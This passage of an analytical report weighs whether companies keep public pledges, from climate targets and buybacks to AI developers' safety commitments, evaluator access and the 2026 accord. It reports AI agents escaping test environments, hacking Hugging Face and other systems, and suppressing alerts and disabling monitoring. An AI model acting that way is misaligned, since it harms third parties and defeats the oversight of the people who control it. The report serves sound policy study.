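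Some shareholders tried to hold the companies to the statement by submitting more than 40 proposals about its implementation. Most of the companies replied explicitly that joining the statement did not require the changes the shareholders wanted, and none accepted that it required any change. This is a defense against the charge of breaking a promise, because a company can't break a pledge that requires nothing. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

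A company could also have thought it needed no changes because it already treated everyone well. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested this in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* by comparing 141 signatories with other public companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size and industry. The signatories had broken environmental and labor laws more often and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower, and by some measures were higher. The signatories also did not improve relative to the other companies after signing.

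Raghunandan and Rajgopal caution that they could follow the companies for only a short time. The first full year after the statement was 2020, when the pandemic disrupted most businesses. But a company that already served its employees and communities unusually well should have had a better record before 2019, and the pandemic can't have affected that earlier record.

Rating agencies nevertheless scored the signatories as more responsible than the other companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had found earlier that such scores reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it complies with the law. This may be why the firms in the climate study kept their good ratings after missing their targets.

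Glambosky, Jory and Ngo (2023) report more favorable evidence about the pledge in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, a study of 163 signatories. The signatories' shares rose by 0.24 to 0.40 percent more than expected in the days around the announcement. In later quarters, the companies cut share buybacks relative to similar companies that had not signed. Glambosky and colleagues interpret this as a shift away from serving only shareholders, and argue that investors expected the new approach to make the companies more valuable.

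The share-price result is less certain than a sample of 163 companies might suggest, because they all made the pledge on the same day. Any other news that helped large American companies that week could be mistaken for a response to the pledge. Even if investors welcomed the statement, they might have expected the companies to get good publicity without changing anything. The drop in share purchases is better evidence of a change in behavior, but it doesn't show that employees or communities received the money instead.

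### Do firms that pledge behave differently?

Companies that make specific environmental pledges tend to follow through. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) found in *Firm Commitments* that companies' emissions were significantly lower in the four years after they committed to a climate target than in the four years before. Bauer and colleagues found that five years after a pledge, companies' emissions were about 14 percent lower than those of companies that made no pledge.

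Hardcopf, Linderman and Shah (2024), in *Do Firms Follow through on Environmental Commitments?*, studied 442 US manufacturers and also found that they generally followed through. The researchers counted how many of 50 environmental management practices a company had adopted in the year of the commitment and the year after, but didn't measure pollution.

This measure may make the companies look more reliable than they were. About 30 of the 50 practices listed in *Do Firms Follow through on Environmental Commitments?* depend on whether the company reports, describes or claims to be doing something. Others depend on whether it has a policy, such as one to reduce emissions. A company that announces a commitment could easily adopt such a policy the same year without changing anything in its factories.

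Even a real fall in emissions after a pledge doesn't prove that the pledge caused it. Suppose a power company pledges in 2025 to cut its emissions by 30 percent by 2030, and meets the target by closing a coal plant in 2027, as it had planned to do before the pledge. A researcher would find that the company's emissions fell relative to both its own past and companies that made no pledge, but they would have fallen just as much without the pledge.

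Companies choose whether to make a pledge, so this problem is hard to avoid. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit. Those with higher emissions tended to make weaker commitments, such as promises to cut emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. A steelmaker that cut its emissions per ton of steel by 20 percent could keep such a promise and still emit 60 percent more in total if it doubled its output. According to the published version of *Firm Commitments*, the commitments have had only a small effect on the emissions of companies as a whole.

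Bauer and colleagues found that in the United States, large companies with high emissions were the most likely to make pledges. They think a pledge reveals what a company privately expects to do, and they don't claim that it causes emissions to fall. They also cite Berg and colleagues, who found that companies often lower their reported emissions by selling polluting assets. The new owner may keep running those assets, in which case total emissions may not fall at all.

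Pledges may be more binding when managers have a personal stake in them. In their study of target announcements, Jiang and colleagues found that among firms whose shares fell when they announced a target, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social performance later cut their emissions intensity significantly. This suggests that such pay can make managers keep an unpopular promise, although firms that were serious about cutting emissions may also have been more likely to adopt it.

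A pledge that only reveals a company's plans can be useful to outsiders, but it doesn't protect them if those plans change. The manufacturers' record suggests that this risk is real. Hardcopf and colleagues found that companies tended not to follow through if they were short of resources or were receiving bad environmental publicity when they made the commitment. Those short of resources may have found the promise too expensive to keep, while those with bad publicity may have made it mainly to repair their image.

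### When companies promise to buy back shares

Investors appear to hold companies to at least one kind of public promise, the share buyback. Companies often announce that they will buy back some of their own shares, which returns money to shareholders, but they usually have no obligation to buy the full amount. A company that announces a $1 billion buyback and buys only $400 million of shares has a completion rate of 40 percent.

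Bonaimé (2012), in *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns*, found that a company's past completion rate helps predict how much of its next buyback it will complete. Share prices also responded better to buyback announcements from companies that had completed more of their earlier buybacks. Hsu, Hwang and Lee (2018), in *Managerial Commitment to Open-Market Repurchases and Announcement Returns*, also found that investors take a company's record into account.

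Bonaimé found that companies with low completion rates were more likely to turn to accelerated repurchases, in which a company typically pays a bank in advance and receives most of the shares immediately. Because these repurchases are much harder to abandon, a company that has lost credibility can use them to offer investors a firmer commitment.

Reputation may not explain the whole correlation. A company with steady profits can more easily complete its buybacks, for example, and investors may respond well to its announcements because of those profits. But the pattern is what one would expect if breaking a promise made the next one less valuable.

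Better information may also make companies more likely to keep these promises. CXO Advisory, an investment research website, summarizes a study of buybacks before and after a disclosure rule. Before the rule, companies had completed an average of 62.6 percent of a buyback 20 months after announcing it. After the rule, they had completed 80.3 percent, and the share that completed the whole buyback rose from 41 to 60 percent. Other things may have changed at the same time, such as how much cash companies had.

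Several differences from climate targets could explain why investors respond to a company's record on buybacks. A buyback directly benefits shareholders, who as counterparties can sell their shares or pay less for them. They can calculate a completion rate from two numbers, usually within a couple of years of the announcement. A company that wants its next buyback to raise the share price also has a reason to complete this one. Companies replace expired climate targets with new ones too, but they may get credit for the new target even if they missed the last one.

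### What makes a pledge easy to drop

A distant deadline delays the penalty for breaking a pledge, and someone else may bear it. Bolton and Kacperczyk give the example of the drug company Pfizer, which had two emissions targets approved in 2015, a 20 percent cut between 2012 and 2020 and a 60 percent cut between 2000 and 2050. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a penalty of $100 million in 2050 would have been worth only about $18 million in 2015. Few of the executives who set the target will still be in charge in 2050. A nearer target, such as Pfizer's for 2020, lets outsiders see sooner whether the company is keeping its word.

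Vague terms let a company deny that it broke a pledge, as the Business Roundtable's signatories did. Even a numerical target can be ambiguous. Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either the local power grid's average or the renewable energy they have paid for. In *Emission Impossible*, a summary of a report by the business research organization the Conference Board, Tonello (2026) notes that NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero emissions in 2025 based on the renewable energy they had paid for, but substantial emissions based on the grid average. If a target doesn't specify the measure, a company might claim success on one while failing on the other. An AI developer that promised "adequate" safety testing would have even more room for interpretation.

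When a firm makes a pledge to everyone, it may also be unclear whether any particular group has grounds to complain. If a signatory of the Business Roundtable's statement raises wages by paying its suppliers less, the statement doesn't make clear whether the firm has kept its promise. Most of the people harmed by a missed climate target don't do business with the firm, so they can't punish it by leaving.

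Finally, a company can drop a pledge without saying so. Jiang and colleagues found that targets were more likely to disappear in countries that required firms to publish environmental information. They suggest that firms there may have been under more pressure to succeed, which made dropping a target less damaging than openly missing it. They recommend that regulators make companies report their progress toward a target every year, and that monitoring groups pay particular attention to targets that disappear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2024 that covered certain climate targets, but Tonello reports that efforts to rescind it are under way.

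### The targets for 2030

Climate targets are now normal for the largest American companies. According to Tonello, 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34 percent in the broader Russell 3000.

Many of these companies are not on track to meet their targets. Of the S&P 500 companies with a target for their direct emissions, 58 percent reported that those emissions had stayed flat or risen between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 40 percent for companies with a target for emissions from purchased electricity, and 62 percent for those with a target for emissions by their suppliers and customers. These companies could still meet their targets by making large cuts later. In a Conference Board poll, only 24 percent of corporate sustainability executives were confident about most of their company's targets.

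Keeping the promises may also have become more expensive. In the poll, 55 percent of executives said costs or competing uses for capital were likely to make their company adjust or delay its targets. AI is one source of pressure, because data centers need a lot of electricity and compete for the same investment. Google's electricity demand, for instance, rose 37 percent in 2025.

The Conference Board advises companies to distinguish between three reasons for changing a target: better data or a new method of calculation, a finding that the original plan is no longer feasible, and reduced ambition. It considers reduced ambition the most damaging to a company's reputation, so a company that is lowering its ambition has a reason to describe the decision as a change of method. Outsiders will have trouble telling the difference unless the company publishes enough to compare the new target with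 the old one.

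## What followed when AI developers dropped or missed pledges?

AI developers have kept several safety pledges that required little sacrifice, and have dropped or narrowed some that would have required a lot. There is no sign that customers left because of dropped or narrowed pledges. Employees and state officials have reacted more strongly, mostly to visible things such as a cyberattack or a contract clause. The table lists the main pledges and their status as of early December 2026.

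| Pledge | Outcome | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Let the UK government test models (several developers, 2023) | Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it by June 2024. OpenAI's record was unclear. | – |
| Spend 20 percent of computing power on alignment research (OpenAI, 2023) | A former researcher says OpenAI missed it. | The chief executive reaffirmed the pledge in August 2024. |
| Eight White House commitments (16 companies, 2023–24) | By the end of 2024, companies had published evidence of meeting about half of the requirements, on average. | – |
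| Pause if safety measures fall behind (Anthropic, September 2023) | Anthropic openly dropped it on February 24, 2026. | Pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. |
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's (Anthropic, September 2026) | Anthropic largely kept it in October 2026. | – |
| The same (OpenAI, September 12, 2026) | OpenAI announced much narrower access in November 2026. | No standards exist yet, and access should deepen. |
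| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (six companies, September 29, 2026) | The first deadline is December 31, 2026. | – |

### Early pledges on testing and computing power

In 2023, leading developers pledged to share their models with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests them for dangers. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was uncertain whether it had also shared them before launch, when a bad result could still delay a release.

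OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar agreement with the institute's US counterpart in August 2024. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US testers got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and about half of their attempts gave them control of the computer systems the agent was using. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes specific flaws that the company had missed. Developers have good reason to keep a promise like this one, because it brings them expert help in finding faults they would want to fix anyway.

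OpenAI's 2023 pledge was far more expensive. The company promised to devote 20 percent of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later said the company had not kept the pledge. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20 percent of computing resources on safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

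"Safety measures" is a broader term than "alignment research." A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon is a safety measure, but it may do nothing to align the model. The meaning of a percentage also depends on when the total is measured. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes the pledge and 1,000 three years later, 20 percent could mean 20 units or 200. Leike had worked inside OpenAI, so his statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but only the company has the records needed to verify it.

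### Scoring the pledges

Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. They looked for evidence of each indicator in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

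The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The individual scores imply the lower figure, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two seem to have met one, which makes eight out of a possible 48.

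A company could score low without breaking its promise, because it got no credit for anything it hadn't published, and only one of the eight commitments required publication. Companies may have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, for example. High scores can also mislead. The average for labeling AI-generated images and audio was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

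Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers who looked at the same evidence initially agreed on only 76 percent of the scores. The July 2023 version of the commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's current best. Read literally, it never covered new models from a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. The version that eight more companies signed in September compared each new model with the company's own best.

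We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already working in ways that fit the commitments. Researchers who study climate pledges face the same difficulty.

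At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers made further commitments built around frontier safety frameworks. Several leading frameworks have since become weaker. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine developers for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified levels of danger.

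Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Elon Musk's company xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got failing grades, and none of them answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index penalizes developers who publish their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

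OpenAI could come first in one ranking and get a C in the other because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised in 2023, whereas the institute's reviewers judged whether companies were doing enough. A company that promises little can keep its word and still get a poor grade. The reviewers' grades depend partly on how dangerous they think AI is, and Axios notes that several of them are prominent advocates of caution. The reviewers' finding about the pause commitments depends much less on such views because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

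### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of precaution that models would need as they became more capable. The company promised to stop building more powerful models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build them before it could follow the required procedures.

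On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that has no such promise. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But it now describes some stronger measures, such as securing model weights against theft by foreign governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt them only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

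Anthropic added promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "no hard commitments." It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective than its own, provided the cost is comparable.

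Anthropic mainly argued that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused alone, it said, less careful developers would overtake it and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." The company also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive precautions or a pause.

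Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends the change by arguing that nobody can foresee which precautions will make sense years later, so a rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong ones. He credits the old policy with getting many parts of the company to work together on making models hard to misuse for weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the next level would have required protection against government-backed hackers, and he thinks Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for years, to achieve that in time.

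Karnofsky doesn't think such a pause would have persuaded others to stop. Researchers often can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous, so a company that paused might seem to be raising a false alarm. He says he would have argued for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonorable. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

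Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate precautions would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high. They became more positive after closer study, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it won't pause, they would rather it say so and publish more about the risks. They still worry that Anthropic largely judges its own progress, and that other developers will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

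The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that announcing the change was better than breaking the policy later without warning, but he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and should bear the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks people who break promises should be held to account, even when breaking them is right.

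The disagreement is about what Anthropic had promised. Like a government in excusable default, Anthropic could argue that people knew about the exception from the start, since it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version also let it relax its precautions if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent precautions. But that clause, as thezvi points out, covered a case in which somebody else went first and Anthropic would add little to the risk, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to go first.

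Anthropic employees had also described the promise as firmer than its text. When a critic complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. He has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks the new policy is better but admits that he and colleagues made the old one sound more ironclad than it was, which he says "reflected pretty poor judgement."

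Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had clearly crossed one of the old lines, rather than crossing a line and then failing to pause, but this is a weak defense. A promise to pause matters only when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and it protects nobody if the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches. Anthropic had also already benefited from the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, says the company and its staff used it to dismiss criticism, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruitment. Anthropic may therefore have broken its word, as the critics say, even if Karnofsky is right that keeping it would have been a mistake.

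### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access."

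Anthropic's first choice of evaluator raised doubts. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and will fund its work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and other evaluators have argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other major dealings with the developer.

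By mid-October Anthropic had made a second arrangement, much closer to the pledge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would place six people inside the company with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that they can't see user data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, adds that they received laptops, office space and the company's everyday internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as openly as to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information, but METR may tell readers that it removed something.

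In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the arrangement but says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

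OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, on narrower terms. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
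- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of them has the main task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

They also have much less freedom than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if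 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying that the agreements support its commitments under a White House accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and concludes that it seems to be walking it back. A company that drops a promise without mentioning it avoids having to explain the change, whereas Anthropic explained its own in February. Many firms dropped their 2020 climate targets in the same way. But OpenAI could still widen the access,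 and Transluce already expects a second, broader assessment in early 2027.

Six companies signed the accord on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord calls for controls that monitor what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. President Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

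The signatories met US officials on December 3 and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. These deadlines are nearer and easier to check than most climate targets. It is much less clear what the auditors must be allowed to see. If short assessments on limited topics are enough, a company can fulfill the accord while giving outsiders far less access than Altman promised.

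Access alone wouldn't guarantee a reliable verdict. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether we can learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings.

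### Customers and investors

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Its stated revenue run rate (recent revenue converted to a yearly figure) rose from $14 billion that month to over $30 billion in April, so customers as a group didn't leave.

We can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic lost business because of the change. If its run rate would otherwise have reached $31.6 billion, it lost about 5 percent of its revenue, and nobody outside the company would have noticed. Other factors could easily have hidden such a loss. One of the company's critics, thezvi, considered its models to be at the frontier by then and gave it credit for standing up to the US Department of War in a dispute. A comparison with similar developers that kept their pledges would help, but the July index suggests that Anthropic's leading rivals had weakened theirs too.

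That last point may also explain why customers would stay. A customer who objected to the change couldn't get a firmer promise by moving to OpenAI or Google. Most customers also had little reason to worry about themselves, since Anthropic kept its existing protections and their service didn't change. The pause commitment mainly protected the public from a possible catastrophe, and most people have no contract with Anthropic that they could cancel.

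Even a noticeable loss of customers might not have been enough to make Anthropic keep its promise. In the self-enforcement condition, the gain from a breach was whatever the company would have lost by pausing while its rivals kept going. Suppose a one-year pause would have cost it $10 billion in revenue, and breaking the promise would cost it 5 percent of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion, every year. If δ were 0.8, those yearly losses would be worth $6 billion in total, which is less than the cost of pausing, so the company would still do better to break its promise.

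Investors' reactions are harder to trace. Anthropic was privately held, so it had no daily share price from which to calculate an abnormal return. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that the company used its commitments to attract investors who cared about safety, but he couldn't confirm this, and Thomas declined to discuss fundraising. Investors who put in money for that reason would have grounds to feel misled, but they would also own part of a company whose revenue had doubled in two months.

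The change made people who follow AI policy closely trust Anthropic's promises less. Habryka argues that the company should no longer say it is "committed" to the new policy, only that it intends to follow it. Investors similarly put less trust in companies that failed to complete their share buybacks. But investors can penalize those companies by offering less for their shares, while most of Anthropic's critics have no similar leverage.

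### Employees

Employees have had more success, at least when their own interests were at stake. OpenAI's contracts used to require employees to remain silent and allow the company to take back stock options it had already granted them. In May 2024, the company removed these terms soon after staff and the press objected. Altman said he wanted employees to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so."

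OpenAI had strong reasons to give in on the clauses. Anyone who read them could see what they required, they threatened skilled employees whom the company needed to keep, and OpenAI gave up little by removing them. None of this was true of the pledge on computing power. Outsiders couldn't check Leike's claim that OpenAI had missed it, and keeping it would have used a fifth of the company's most valuable resource. Altman responded to Leike by repeating the promise.

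Staff pressure may also have contributed to the pledges of September 2026. Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But the hacking incidents had already increased the pressure on both companies, so it's hard to say how much the departures mattered.

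In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced the terms for its four evaluators, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

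Whatever the reason for them, dismissals like these could weaken the restraint that reputation places on OpenAI. Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a developer is keeping its word. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders and worried that the company would search their phones. If they keep quiet, outsiders are less likely to notice a breach, so OpenAI can expect less damage to its reputation from committing one.

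### Governments

The US federal government has mostly responded to broken or weakened pledges by inviting new ones. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing." The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry but hasn't announced any penalty. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the companies' frameworks when writing their own laws.

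On November 16, 2026, the day OpenAI signed with its four evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated consumer protection law by misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models.

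In the second claim, Bonta treats a public assurance almost like a promise to customers. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that he wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

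The court has yet to rule on these allegations. If California wins, what OpenAI pays will be a legal penalty, not a result of damage to its reputation. The state also acted only after a real company suffered an attack that OpenAI itself described as unprecedented. No government is known to have penalized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, a decision that had no identifiable victims.

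## When can an AI developer's pledge be relied on?

A pledge is easiest to rely on if outsiders can check it, breaking it would drive away people the developer needs, and keeping it doesn't let rivals get ahead. A promise to publish a risk report every spring might meet all three conditions, while a promise to stop training a dangerous model could easily meet none.

### An example with invented numbers

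Suppose an AI developer earns a rent of 20 a year from being trusted and would gain 30 by breaking a safety pledge. The chance that people notice the breach and blame the developer, q, is 0.8. The table shows the expected loss for different values of δ, the discount factor, and s, the share of its business the developer would lose.

| δ | s | Expected loss | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
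| 0.9 | 50% | 72 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7.2 | No |
| 0.6 | 50% | 12 | No |

In the first row, all future rents are worth 20 × 0.9/0.1 = 180 today. A developer that breaks its pledge has an 80 percent chance of losing half of that, or 90, so its expected loss is 72. The pledge would still hold if the chance of detection fell to one in three, or if only 21 percent of the business were at stake.

Better detection would not make the pledge in the second row reliable, because the developer would lose only 9 even if people were certain to notice a breach. It therefore makes sense to ask whether anyone would act on a breach before asking how closely outsiders can watch the developer.

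### Who can see a breach inside a laboratory

Anyone can check a promise to publish something. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such ratings in the documents OpenAI released alongside its next three models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law. The watchdog could make its case without inside access because OpenAI had specified what it would do and for which models.

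Promises about what happens during training and testing are much harder to check. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know it has broken one. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

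The attack on Hugging Face came to light because the victim was a separate company that could read its own server records. If agents escape their test environment and do no visible harm, the public may have to rely on the developer to notice and report the escape. The Associated Press reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. So for a promise of constant oversight, q could be high when a breach causes a public disaster and close to zero when it is a near miss.

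### Would customers leave?

Business customers have the most money to withdraw. Two of them account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The article draws on the S-1, which Anthropic filed in October 2026 before a planned public sale of shares. In the invented example with δ at 0.9, a developer that lost a fifth of its business would have an expected loss of 28.8, just short of the 30 it gains from a breach. A few large clients acting together could therefore come close to enforcing a pledge.

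These customers need reliable products, and some safety pledges protect them directly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its models could act against a user's intentions, for instance by getting into other companies' systems. A bank that uses AI agents has good reason to care whether the developer can control them. But a promised pause in development might only delay a product the bank wants.

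Sales in the third quarter of 2026 offer a rough test of whether business customers punish developers for losing control of their models. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on July 21, near the start of the quarter. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which he considers slow by its standards. He mentions that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, that another had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

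So customers seem to have alternatives and to use them when a product disappoints. This makes the lack of any visible reaction to the attack more significant, though OpenAI might have grown even faster without it. Anthropic had similar incidents, so a worried customer could not escape the problem by switching.

Instead of relying on a public pledge, a large customer can ask the developer to put a safety promise in their contract, with a right to cancel or get a refund if the developer breaks it. That would give the customer a legal remedy, but it would help the general public only if the customer wanted the same protection as everyone else.

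### Would staff leave?

Skilled researchers are among the people best placed to punish a developer that breaks a safety pledge, because they are scarce and can move to a rival, a university or a nonprofit. Some of them care a great deal about safety. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control."

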